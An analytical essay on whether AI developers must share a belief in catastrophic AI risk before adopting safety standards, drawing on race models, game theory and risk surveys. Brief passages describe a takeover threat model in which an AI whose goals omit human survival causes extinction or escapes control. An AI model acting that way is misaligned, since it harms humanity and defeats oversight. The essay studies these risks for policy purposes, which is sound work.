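# Must AI developers agree that AI is a global risk before safety standards can be adopted?

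## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One proposal holds that safety standards will follow once most AI developers share a basic understanding that the technology could cause a global catastrophe. If that is right, it makes sense to keep explaining the danger to developers until enough of them believe it. There are two reasons to doubt this. Developers who fully understand the danger may carry on anyway because they fear losing ground to a rival. Or governments and large customers may be able to impose standards on developers who never believed in the danger, which would make persuading them unnecessary.

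### Where the proposal comes from

Versions of the idea differ over who needs persuading, and of what. Alexey Turchin, who wrote *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008) about the risk of human extinction in this century, later drew a chart of ways to prevent it, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2014), and revised it until 2017. One entry reads "FAI theory promotion to all AI developers". FAI stands for friendly AI, an older name for AI whose goals are reliably good for people. This proposal is related but different, because Turchin wanted developers to receive a technical theory of how to build safe AI. A developer could adopt such a theory because it works, without believing that AI threatens the world.

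A later paper, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, explains the reasoning behind that entry more clearly. Turchin and Denkenberger argue there that the team that works out how to make AI safe will probably not be the team that first builds a very powerful AI. A safety method that only its inventors use protects nobody, since other groups will build systems without it. They therefore distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which cover every AI on Earth, and they want the safety team to get other teams to adopt its work. The version published in 2019, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, gives the hoped-for result as safety theory "distributed among main players and used by every AI creator". It also lists things that might make a race to build AI less dangerous, and one of these, wider acceptance of the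 idea of AI safety among researchers, is much closer to the proposal.

Turchin and Denkenberger suggested training for AI researchers, public safety recommendations and general promotion of the idea, and admitted that none of these guarantees a result. They also applied the condition to law, saying that countries could neither create nor enforce a ban on dangerous self-improving AI without understanding the risks. But presumably the people who need to understand the risks are lawmakers and the officials who enforce the ban, and a legislature can understand a risk that the industry denies.

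More recent versions of the claim name different people to be persuaded. In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened a meeting of scientists from several countries. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to build "a shared understanding of risks" and to inform talks between governments. In *A bump on the road* (2024), the futurist David Wood described a path to safe AI in which heads of state and other powerful people around the world first come to appreciate that restraining dangerous AI is in their mutual self-interest, and then adopt a basic safety framework. Wood keeps the order of events in the original proposal but replaces the AI groups with political leaders. This change matters a good deal because political leaders, unlike AI researchers, can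 bind developers who disagree with them.

### Catastrophe, extinction, developers and standards

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Writers often set the minimum at ten million deaths, but the threshold varies. In a 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the essay collection that did much to popularise the term, Bayesian Investor said the book was mainly about disasters that would kill a billion people or more. (The reviewer also remarked that few people trying to create AI seemed to understand the possibilities the book described, which is the complaint the proposal was supposed to answer.) Turchin and Denkenberger were stricter in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, where they counted only human extinction or the end of civilisation.

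An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The second half of that definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also counts a future in which people survive but never realise their potential. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, defines AI existential safety as preventing risks at least as morally bad as extinction. The choice of term or definition affects how much agreement one should expect. Someone who accepts that AI might help a terrorist kill ten million people can still think it absurd that AI might kill everyone, and would then agree that AI poses a risk of "catastrophe" but not of "extinction".

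*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. *Superintelligence* means a system that performs far above human level. A *developer* is an organisation that builds advanced AI. Its leaders decide what it does, and its staff may disagree with them. Academic AI researchers, who answer most of the surveys, often don't work for a developer, so a majority view among researchers is weak evidence of what developers' leaders believe.

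A *safety standard* is a stated requirement for building or releasing AI safely. It may be a voluntary promise, a technical norm or a legal duty. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a summary of international policy, lists the most common requirements: testing and evaluation before release, incident reporting, and protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that a thief could copy. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes a stronger standard. Before releasing any model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe, and independent auditors would check it. Whether developers "adopt safety standards" depends heavily on which kind one means, because a company could quickly promise to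 meet the first, while the second could stop it from selling its best product.

### Why AI might be such a risk

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has few steps. Developers are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything. They train these systems rather than writing in the goals by hand, and they can't reliably check which goals the training has produced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how a sufficiently capable system whose goals leave out human survival could cause extinction deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. People could also cause a less exotic catastrophe by using a capable AI to make a weapon of mass destruction, even if the AI does only what they ask. Critics accept some of this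 but reject the emphasis. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Someone who agrees can still want strict rules for AI companies, perhaps more than a company chief who fears extinction does.

### Five degrees of agreement

"Agreeing that AI is a global risk" can describe at least five different states of mind, and much of the dispute over the proposal comes from people switching between them.

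1. *Awareness*: a developer has heard the claim that AI could cause a global catastrophe.
2. *Acceptance*: it believes the risk is real enough to matter.
3. *Priority*: it ranks the risk high among the problems that deserve attention.
4. *Willingness to pay*: it would give up money, time or market position to reduce the risk.
5. *Common knowledge*: developers are willing to pay, each knows that the others are, and each knows that this is known.

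Most of the available evidence concerns acceptance and priority, which are easy to ask about. David Wood's blog post *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (dw2, 2023) reported a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which 36% of 327 respondents found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe on the level of all-out nuclear war this century. This result measures acceptance but not priority, since a respondent could agree and never think about the matter again.

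The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that many prominent researchers and company heads signed in 2023, goes further. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it ranks the risk high but commits the signatory to no expense, because a global priority gives no one in particular responsibility for the work. The organisers also wrote that they hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. If they succeeded, that is a real achievement, since people who keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish may speak up when they learn that others share their concern. But to adopt a standard that costs money, developers would need common knowledge that the others will pay too, and signatures on a statement of concern do not provide that.

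An invented company shows how wide the gap can be between accepting that AI is a global risk and being willing to pay to reduce it. Halden builds AI models, earns $60 million a year and has enough cash for fourteen months. Its five directors have read the arguments, and each sincerely believes there is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill ten million people by 2050. A survey would record all five as accepting the risk. An outside body now offers Halden a standard under which independent testers would examine its next model for three months before release. Fees and lost sales would cost Halden $20 million.

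The directors decline, though they all still put the risk at one in twenty. They think a catastrophe would probably start with a larger company's system, and that testing their own model would lower the overall risk by perhaps a hundredth of a percentage point. Against ten million deaths, that would still save a thousand lives on average, at $20,000 each, which a health ministry would consider very good value. But Halden would bear the whole cost, which might finish the company, while almost all of the benefit would go to strangers. Convincing the directors that the danger is greater would do little to change this. If they raised their estimate to one in ten, the benefit would double on paper, but the company's finances would stay the same.

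Halden's directors might accept the tests if they were sure that every rival would too, because the risk would then fall further and no competitor would gain three months on them. The rivals' directors may privately feel the same way. But as long as none of them knows that the others do, each will decline, and an observer will wrongly conclude that none of them cares about the risk.

The five degrees do not strictly build on one another, either. A developer can pay for safety without accepting that AI is a global risk. Turchin and Denkenberger pointed out that builders would not need to be persuaded to adopt a method for making any AI pursue the goals its builder chose, since every sensible builder wants a system that does as intended. They added that such a builder could still choose bad goals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*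 makes a similar point about a much stricter measure, an international halt to building superintelligence. Its authors want the halt because they fear that AI will escape human control, but they expect that others could support it for different reasons, such as mass unemployment or instability between states. So a coalition for a standard may be much larger than the group that shares the fear behind it.

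### Necessary, attainable, sufficient

The proposal combines several claims. One is that agreement is *necessary*, meaning that developers will not adopt safety standards without it. Another is that agreement is *sufficient*, meaning that once developers agree, they will adopt the standards. Agreement could be necessary without being sufficient. A clear case of developers adopting a serious standard while most of them dismissed the global risk would count against necessity. Developers who accepted the risk but adopted no standard, or dropped one when it became expensive, would count against sufficiency. A weaker claim, that agreement makes standards come sooner or work better, could survive both kinds of case.

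How plausible each claim looks depends on the degree of agreement it assumes. Awareness is close to necessary for any standard written with global catastrophe in mind, because someone has to have heard of a danger to write a rule against it, though that person need not be a developer. Common knowledge of willingness to pay is nearly sufficient, almost by definition, because if every developer will bear the cost and knows that the others will, little remains except to settle the details. These two versions are not very informative, and the one worth arguing about concerns acceptance, perhaps with priority added, because that is the kind of agreement that persuasion might produce and that surveys and public statements record.

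The proposal also needs agreement to be attainable before developers build systems that could cause a catastrophe, because agreement afterwards is useless. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that a world body strong enough to police AI would win support only after a spectacular accident, and they noted that nobody had agreed on which lesser incidents should count as a warning. If they are right, the most persuasive evidence will come from the harm that the standards should have prevented.

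Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the term *majoritarian strategy* for a plan that needs most actors, but not all, to cooperate. Whether persuading "most" developers is enough depends on what the rest can do. Suppose nine out of ten developers accept the risk and adopt strict standards. If the tenth is a small firm years behind, the proposal has succeeded for practical purposes, but if it has the most computing power and the most advanced model, the danger is about the same as before.

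## The case that developers must be convinced first

A government can require AI companies to test their systems, but it can't easily make the people who run the tests take them seriously. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy warned that regulation may fail if developers follow only the letter of the rules while privately regarding them as a nuisance and the fears behind them as overblown. So it might be necessary to convince not only governments but also the much larger group of people who work in the field.

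Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation, though they were unsure which form would work best, and they never said that rules are useless unless developers are convinced. One plan in their survey did make agreement a formal condition. Under Grant Wilson's proposed treaty, states would have to regulate dangerous research, or even ban it temporarily, once a panel of experts agreed that there was a reasonable level of concern. But agreement within a panel is far easier to get than agreement among most developers.

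### How doubt could weaken a rule

Suppose a law requires every developer to check, before release, whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. One company thinks the idea is silly. It gives two engineers a week, and they type in some direct questions. The model refuses to answer, and the company reports that it found no evidence of danger. Another company is frightened of what it might find. It hires biologists, retrains a copy of the model not to refuse, and spends two months trying to get usable instructions out of it. Both companies have obeyed the law, but only the second has learned much about its model, and an official who reads both reports may not be able to tell which company tested more thoroughly.

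Lawmakers could respond by writing the biologists and the two months into the law. That would help until the methods changed and the list went out of date. It would be better for the regulator to run the tests itself. Tax inspectors don't need taxpayers to believe in taxation, because the inspectors can look at the accounts. So how convinced developers must be depends on how much a rule leaves to their judgment. Where a rule leaves a lot to judgment, the chief executive's beliefs may matter less than those of the staff who design the tests and the managers who decide what to do about a bad result.

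Doubt among developers can also do damage earlier, while officials are still writing the rule. They must define which systems it covers and what counts as passing, which is hard. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported an argument by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that no clear line separates AGI from ordinary, specialised AI, and that attempts to draw one have failed. Officials will therefore need help from people who build these systems. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary may sincerely suggest a definition that leaves its own products out. But a drafting committee needs perhaps a dozen good engineers who take the danger seriously, and a field in which only one person in ten does could supply many times that number.

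Developers also have political influence, because they have money and can tell legislators that a rule will drive jobs abroad. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that lobbying strongly affects legislation, and that established interests would gain either from speeding AI up or from holding it back. If the leading developers ask for a rule, its opponents lose their best argument, which is that the people who understand the technology see no need for it. Convincing developers therefore helps anyone who wants a law, but it isn't essential, because a legislature can overrule an industry. It also doesn't guarantee support, since a company can believe in the risk and still lobby against a particular bill because of what it would cost.

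The last mechanism concerns what developers expect of each other. Halden's directors turned down the tests partly because they had no assurance that their rivals would accept them. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), by Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni, describes a similar problem with ethical guidelines for AI research. Guidelines have multiplied, but they often lack effective enforcement, and researchers can typically gain by ignoring them. This creates a social dilemma in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but no one has an individual reason to.

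When nobody enforces a promise, a developer has to guess whether its rivals will keep it. Evidence that they really fear a catastrophe gives it reason to think they will, even when no one is watching. Such fear can therefore partly replace inspection, but only if other developers can see it. Models of AI races suggest that the fear of losing may be stronger than the fear of catastrophe.

### How many developers have to cooperate

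None of this settles how many developers must be convinced. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished three kinds of strategy by how many people have to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, so one person or a small group can block it by refusing. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies unworkable and local ones usually the most plausible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change.

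Persuading most developers is a majoritarian strategy. According to Yudkowsky, such a strategy makes sense for AI under two assumptions:

- The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself.
- A majority of friendly AIs can protect humanity from a minority of unfriendly ones.

He compared this to human society before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and those who didn't could do damage, but not on a global scale. In such a world, most AI researchers would not want to build a dangerous system, and once someone worked out how to build a safe one, the others would copy it. A law could require researchers to publish their safety plans, or punish those whose AIs caused harm. Some dangerous systems would still appear, but the friendly majority could contain them.

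If the assumptions are false, a majority is not enough. Yudkowsky insisted that the technology determines whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and that people can no more choose this than they can choose the speed of light. This seems too strong. People can't choose how capable an AI could become, but they can make a given AI less dangerous, for example by getting laboratories to screen orders for the DNA of deadly viruses. Every such defence makes the majoritarian strategy a little more realistic, and a laboratory can adopt it without an opinion on AI.

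Yudkowsky's other objection was that a majoritarian strategy takes decades, because its supporters have to build a movement from nothing and then defeat its opponents. They also need luck and a public that is willing to listen. He warned that history makes such efforts look more successful than they are, because historians write about the movements that had an effect and neglect the far greater number that came to nothing. He advised people not to attempt such a strategy unless they were ready to give their whole lives to it. He wrote this eighteen years ago, so a movement that started then has already had nearly two decades.

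In 2008 he preferred the local strategy of making sure that the first AI to pass some critical level of ability was friendly. He expected sharp jumps in AI ability, after which the first system past the threshold might decide everyone's future. If the jumps didn't come, he thought, people could still switch to making most AIs friendly, whereas a plan designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if they did. Bayesian Investor, the reviewer who called the chapter probably the most important in the book, found some of its claims about speed implausible but noticed that the argument doesn't depend on them. It requires only that whoever gets there first has a large advantage, and the size of that advantage depends only weakly on how fast AI improves. So a reader who expects gradual progress can't assume that a majority of careful developers will be enough.

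How many developers must agree also depends on the type of standard. Yudkowsky classed slowing down a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting it as something that tends to require unanimity. If most of the leading developers spend three months testing each model, the field will probably move more slowly, even if a few refuse. But if most developers agree never to build a certain kind of system and a single developer builds it anyway, the agreement has failed.

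### The arithmetic of universal compliance

If a standard works only when every developer complies, small doubts about each developer add up to a large doubt about whether the standard will work. Suppose each of *n* developers complies with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is *pⁿ*.

| Number of groups | Chance that each complies | Chance that all comply |
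|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% |

If ten groups each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that at least six comply is over 99%, which is safe enough when only a majority is needed. But the chance that all ten comply is only about one in three.

These figures offer some encouragement to those who favour persuasion. With ten groups, a seemingly small increase in each group's reliability, from 90% to 99%, lifts the chance of full compliance from 35% to 90%. But argument may be a poor way to achieve that increase, because it works best on people who are willing to listen, and the holdouts are more likely to be people who aren't. Inspections and penalties might do more to make them comply.

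The calculation also assumes that developers decide independently and only once, when in fact they watch one another and have to comply year after year. Suppose the mood in the industry is equally likely to be good, in which case each of ten groups complies with probability 98%, or bad, in which case each complies with probability 82%. Each group's average chance of complying is still 90%, but the chance that all ten comply rises from 35% to about 48%, because refusals tend to occur together. Having to comply every year lowers the chance. If ten groups each have a 99% chance of complying in any given year, the chance that all of them comply for ten years is only 37%.

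Even developers who are all sincerely worried about the risk, and not motivated by greed, can fail in this way. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed that when several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether to take it, someone will take it more often than is best. They called this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose that ten careful developers could each release the same kind of model, that the model is too dangerous to release, and that each developer has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 65%.

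Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone. A reply titled *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts their mathematics but points out that the central result depends on the agents being irrational. A rational developer would notice that its decision to release the model matters only if the other nine hold back. In that case, they have probably judged the model dangerous, which gives the developer a reason to distrust its own judgment. According to the reply, even rational and altruistic agents may not avoid the mistake entirely, and they can do far better by taking a majority vote. But if ten developers agree to vote on releases and respect the result, they have adopted a safety standard. Shared worry might lead them to discuss a vote, but they would still have to set it up.

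### Why researchers doubt the risk, and what might change their minds

The case for persuasion also depends on whether persuasion works, which depends on why people doubt the risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, published seven years after his survey with Sotala, Yampolskiy (2021) distinguished people who deny that even existing AI systems pose any risk from those who are sceptical about future, superintelligent ones. He thought scepticism about future systems more reasonable because nobody can test them yet. He also wrote that people often deny the risk implicitly, by accepting the science but not acting on it. By that standard Halden's directors are in denial, although all five accept the risk. This use of the word is unhelpful because it treats a company that can't afford to act as if it had failed to understand.

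Some of the causes Yampolskiy listed are forms of ignorance. Many critics have not read the main books and papers on AI risk, or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Others are distinguished AI researchers whose expertise is in other areas, such as computer vision. He compared them to a cement expert who advises on where to put a building's emergency exits.

The other causes have more to do with motive. People whose salary, reputation and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and they may fear that any concession will lead to a moratorium or a ban. He compared them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also borrowed a suggestion from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the idea of a machine smarter than any human threatens people's sense of their own worth, which might lead some to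 reject it even if it is true.

Yampolskiy sorted the doubters' arguments into six groups, covering priorities, technology, AI safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous objections. Many question the risk itself, claiming that superintelligence is too far off to worry about or that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. Others object to discussing or acting on the risk, on the grounds that public talk of danger could cost the field its funding, or that safety work slows a project down and lets less careful groups win. Someone who fully believes that AI might kill millions could still make either of these last two arguments, and better evidence of the danger would not answer them.

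Yampolskiy's main remedy was education. He thought it difficult for an intelligent person to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. He took several more specific suggestions from Baum: educate prominent people, make spreading misinformation damaging to a person's reputation, and build a consensus among experts and then publicise it. He also cited research on how to introduce AI risk to general audiences, which recommends letting people think the question through for themselves, mentioning well-known figures who share the concern, and avoiding overly vivid disaster scenarios.

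These remedies address ignorance much better than self-interest. A reading list won't do much to persuade people who reject the risk because their income depends on doing so. He also proposed a government certificate that would let companies advertise their products as safe AI, which might do more because it would make safety profitable. He didn't estimate how many researchers doubt the risk for each reason, so we can't tell from his account which remedy would change the most minds. But it suggests that some developers will adopt standards only after the incentives change, which counts against the view that they must be convinced first.

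### If the doubters are right

Developers who doubt that AI is a global risk may be right, though the case for convincing them first rests on the assumption that they are wrong. If they are right, a successful campaign would lead them to spend money, and perhaps delay useful products, because of a danger that doesn't exist. Persuasion is a neutral goal only if the persuaders could also change their own minds.

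People can have selfish reasons for believing something true, so their motives don't settle who is right. AI safety researchers have interests too, and Yampolskiy acknowledged that he would benefit if his field flourished. He is less even-handed about expert opinion. He cited a broad consensus in the AI safety community, but answered the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that nobody gets to vote on facts. This is a fair reply, but it applies equally to the consensus he cited. People who think the risk is negligible are also unlikely to join the AI safety community.

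He did see some value in doubt. Early AI researchers predicted that machines would soon match human performance, and sceptics who said the problem was harder improved later research. He also suggested that, because both camps are biased, juries of scientists from outside the field could evaluate the evidence for particular claims. A jury is a better idea than an education campaign because it could decide against the people who set it up.

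Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey gives doubters a more modest answer that doesn't require them to believe a catastrophe is likely. They argued that to ignore the risk completely, a person has to be confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that people can do little useful work on the problem yet, or that it wouldn't matter if AI destroyed humanity. They thought experts disagreed too much about when AGI would arrive for anyone to be confident that it was remote, and such confidence is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2014. The belief that AGI would pose no major risk depends less on dates, so progress in AI alone needn't change the minds of people who hold it.

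This argument requires developers to give up their certainty, which is much easier than accepting an alarming forecast but also achieves less. A developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten has good reason to pay for research. Whether it should also accept a standard that costs a third of its annual revenue, as Halden's would have, depends on where in that range the actual chance falls.

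Persuasion could also make matters worse. Some people who are told that AI could soon be powerful enough to end the world will want to build it first. A participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, thought there was a strong initial case that publicising the danger had brought advanced AI closer. The same publicity had also helped create the field of AI safety. The participant had mixed feelings about the balance but favoured speaking out by default, because people whose lives are at risk ought to be told. If that is the reason for speaking out, developers should also hear the doubters' best arguments, and some will probably remain unconvinced.

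## The case that agreement is not enough while developers compete

Suppose every company building advanced AI were persuaded that a badly tested system could cause a global catastrophe, and they all agreed on the odds. They would still be competitors, and if one spent months on testing, a rival could use that time to get ahead. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this situation, and in most of them they assume that developers already agree about the risk.

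### A race between two companies

In an invented example, two companies race to build a very powerful AI, and each can be careful or hasty. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 100 and the loser gets 40, because the loser still shares in some of the technology's benefits, such as new medicines. In a catastrophe, both get 0. If both companies make the same choice, each wins half the time, but if only one is hasty, it wins 90% of the time. Both companies know that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 12% if one is hasty and 20% if both are.

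If both companies are careful, each can expect 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 68.6. If only one is hasty, it can expect 0.88 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40) = 82.7, and its careful rival can expect 0.88 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40) = 40.5. If both are hasty, each can expect 0.80 × 70 = 56.

| A company's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 68.6 | 40.5 |
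| Company is hasty | 82.7 | 56.0 |

Each company does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. So both are hasty and get 56 each, although both would have preferred the 68.6 they would each get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each company knows that their joint haste has raised the chance of catastrophe from one in fifty to one in five, and each would gain from a rule that forced both of them to be careful.

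If a rival's safe win is worth 90 to a company instead of 40, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the proceeds, and the other numbers stay the same, the better choice changes. Two careful companies each get 93.1, and one that switches to haste gets only 87.1. Against a hasty rival, a careful company gets 80.1 and a hasty one gets 76. Each company therefore does better by being careful whatever its rival does, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

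We can instead restore the 40 and raise the risk to 40% if one company is hasty and 65% if both are. A lone hasty company then gets 56.4, less than the 68.6 it would get by being careful. A company facing a hasty rival gets 27.6 if it is careful and 24.5 if it is hasty. Being careful is again the better choice in both cases, this time because the companies agree that the danger is greater.

So a developer's behavior depends both on how large the agreed risk is and on how much it would rather win than see a rival win. As with Halden, a survey of whether companies accept the risk wouldn't predict which of them would be careful.

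Scoring a catastrophe as 0 also matters, because it treats the drop from losing the race to a global catastrophe as smaller than the drop from winning to losing. That may be roughly right for a company, strange as it sounds, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. A director who expects to die in the catastrophe, along with her children, would score it far below 0. With the original risks, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does once the catastrophe is scored at −200. So the decision could depend heavily on whether the people in charge consider only the company's losses or also their own and their families'.

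### What trust can and can't do

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who worked at OpenAI, described careful AI development as a collective action problem, the same social dilemma that can undermine voluntary ethical guidelines. They named five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, or confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four are changes to the possible outcomes: a greater benefit when both companies are careful, a smaller loss for a careful company whose rival is hasty, a smaller gain for a hasty company whose rival is careful, and a worse result for both when both are hasty.

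Trust doesn't help in the first version of the game, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful can collect 82.7 by being hasty. But suppose the risk is 40% with one hasty company and 50% with two. If its rival is careful, a company gets 68.6 by being careful and 56.4 by being hasty. If its rival is hasty, it gets 27.6 by being careful and 35 by being hasty. Each company now does best by doing what the other does. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Under Askell and colleagues' rule for when cooperation is rational, a company should be careful here if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its rival will be careful.

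Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, where companies like Halden and its rivals might need only to exchange public assurances to stop racing. Askell and colleagues wrote that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation. They also thought that differing views of the danger make cooperation harder, because a cautious company will expect a less worried rival to exploit it. This supports persuasion, but only when the payoffs already give each company reason to stay careful if the others do, and somebody may have to change the payoffs first.

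Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would do more damage than the company responsible could pay for.

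They admitted that their argument needs at least a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist, since latecomers in many industries do well by learning from the leader's mistakes. They also thought single-round games like the one above make cooperation look harder than it is. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against cheats.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

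*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which any number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weak team can beat a strong one by skipping them.

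The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. In these terms, the first two-company game has an enmity of 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all the teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

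- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, since it matters who wins only if the AI is safe. The expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher *μ* raises it because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less.

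Armstrong and colleagues worked out two further cases, in which each team knows only its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
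| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. At an enmity of 0.5, a race among five teams becomes safer than a race between two once *μ* passes about 3.8.

All the teams in this model agree that the winner will cause a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and they all want to avoid one. The 67% in the table is therefore a risk they take knowingly. Armstrong and colleagues assumed this agreement, so their model can't show that real developers would behave this way, but it does show that teams could take such a risk without being ignorant of it.

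Persuasion could still help indirectly. The model fixes a disaster at 0 and a team's own success at 1, so enmity measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. A team that comes to see a disaster as much worse than it had thought will therefore behave as if it felt less enmity toward its rivals. In the two-company game, lowering the value of a catastrophe from 0 to −200 has the same effect as lowering enmity from 0.6 to 0.2.

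### Whether rivals should know how far ahead they are

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and cuts its precautions if it discovers that its lead is narrow. If this holds for real developers, it is a problem for anyone who wants them to be open with each other about their capabilities.

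Later work casts doubt on the original model's finding that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the smallest advantage guarantees victory in that model, so they added luck. When luck matters enough, public knowledge is often safer, because teams that learn they are far apart in capability compete less fiercely. Their model kept the other main result, that more enmity between teams means more risk.

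In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), openness helps for a different reason. Two firms watch each other over time, and each can respond if the other speeds up. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's setup seems more realistic on this point, since real developers release new models every few months and study each other's closely.

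### Whether a bigger risk stops the race

In the two-company game, a large enough agreed risk made care pay. Recent models disagree about how general this is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that developers race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is. A catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike, so a developer that waits gets no protection from its rival's mistakes. The two-company game produces the same effect with a slight change. If one hasty company creates as much danger as two, the chance of catastrophe is *r* whether one or both are hasty. Against a hasty rival, a company's expected payoff is then (1 − *r*) × 46 if it is careful and (1 − *r*) × 70 if it is hasty, so haste is better even if *r* is 99%.

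Fudenberg and Koh found almost the opposite. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and both firms are in danger whenever the leading firm has advanced beyond what that knowledge can handle. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable. If it is high, permanent racing is not stable, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

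The two results differ because one company can achieve more alone in one case than in the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so everyone becomes safer as soon as the leader pauses. If the rival would create the same danger anyway, pausing achieves nothing. Developers who say they believe in the risk may therefore still doubt that their own caution would reduce it. Halden's directors had this doubt, which is partly why they refused the tests.

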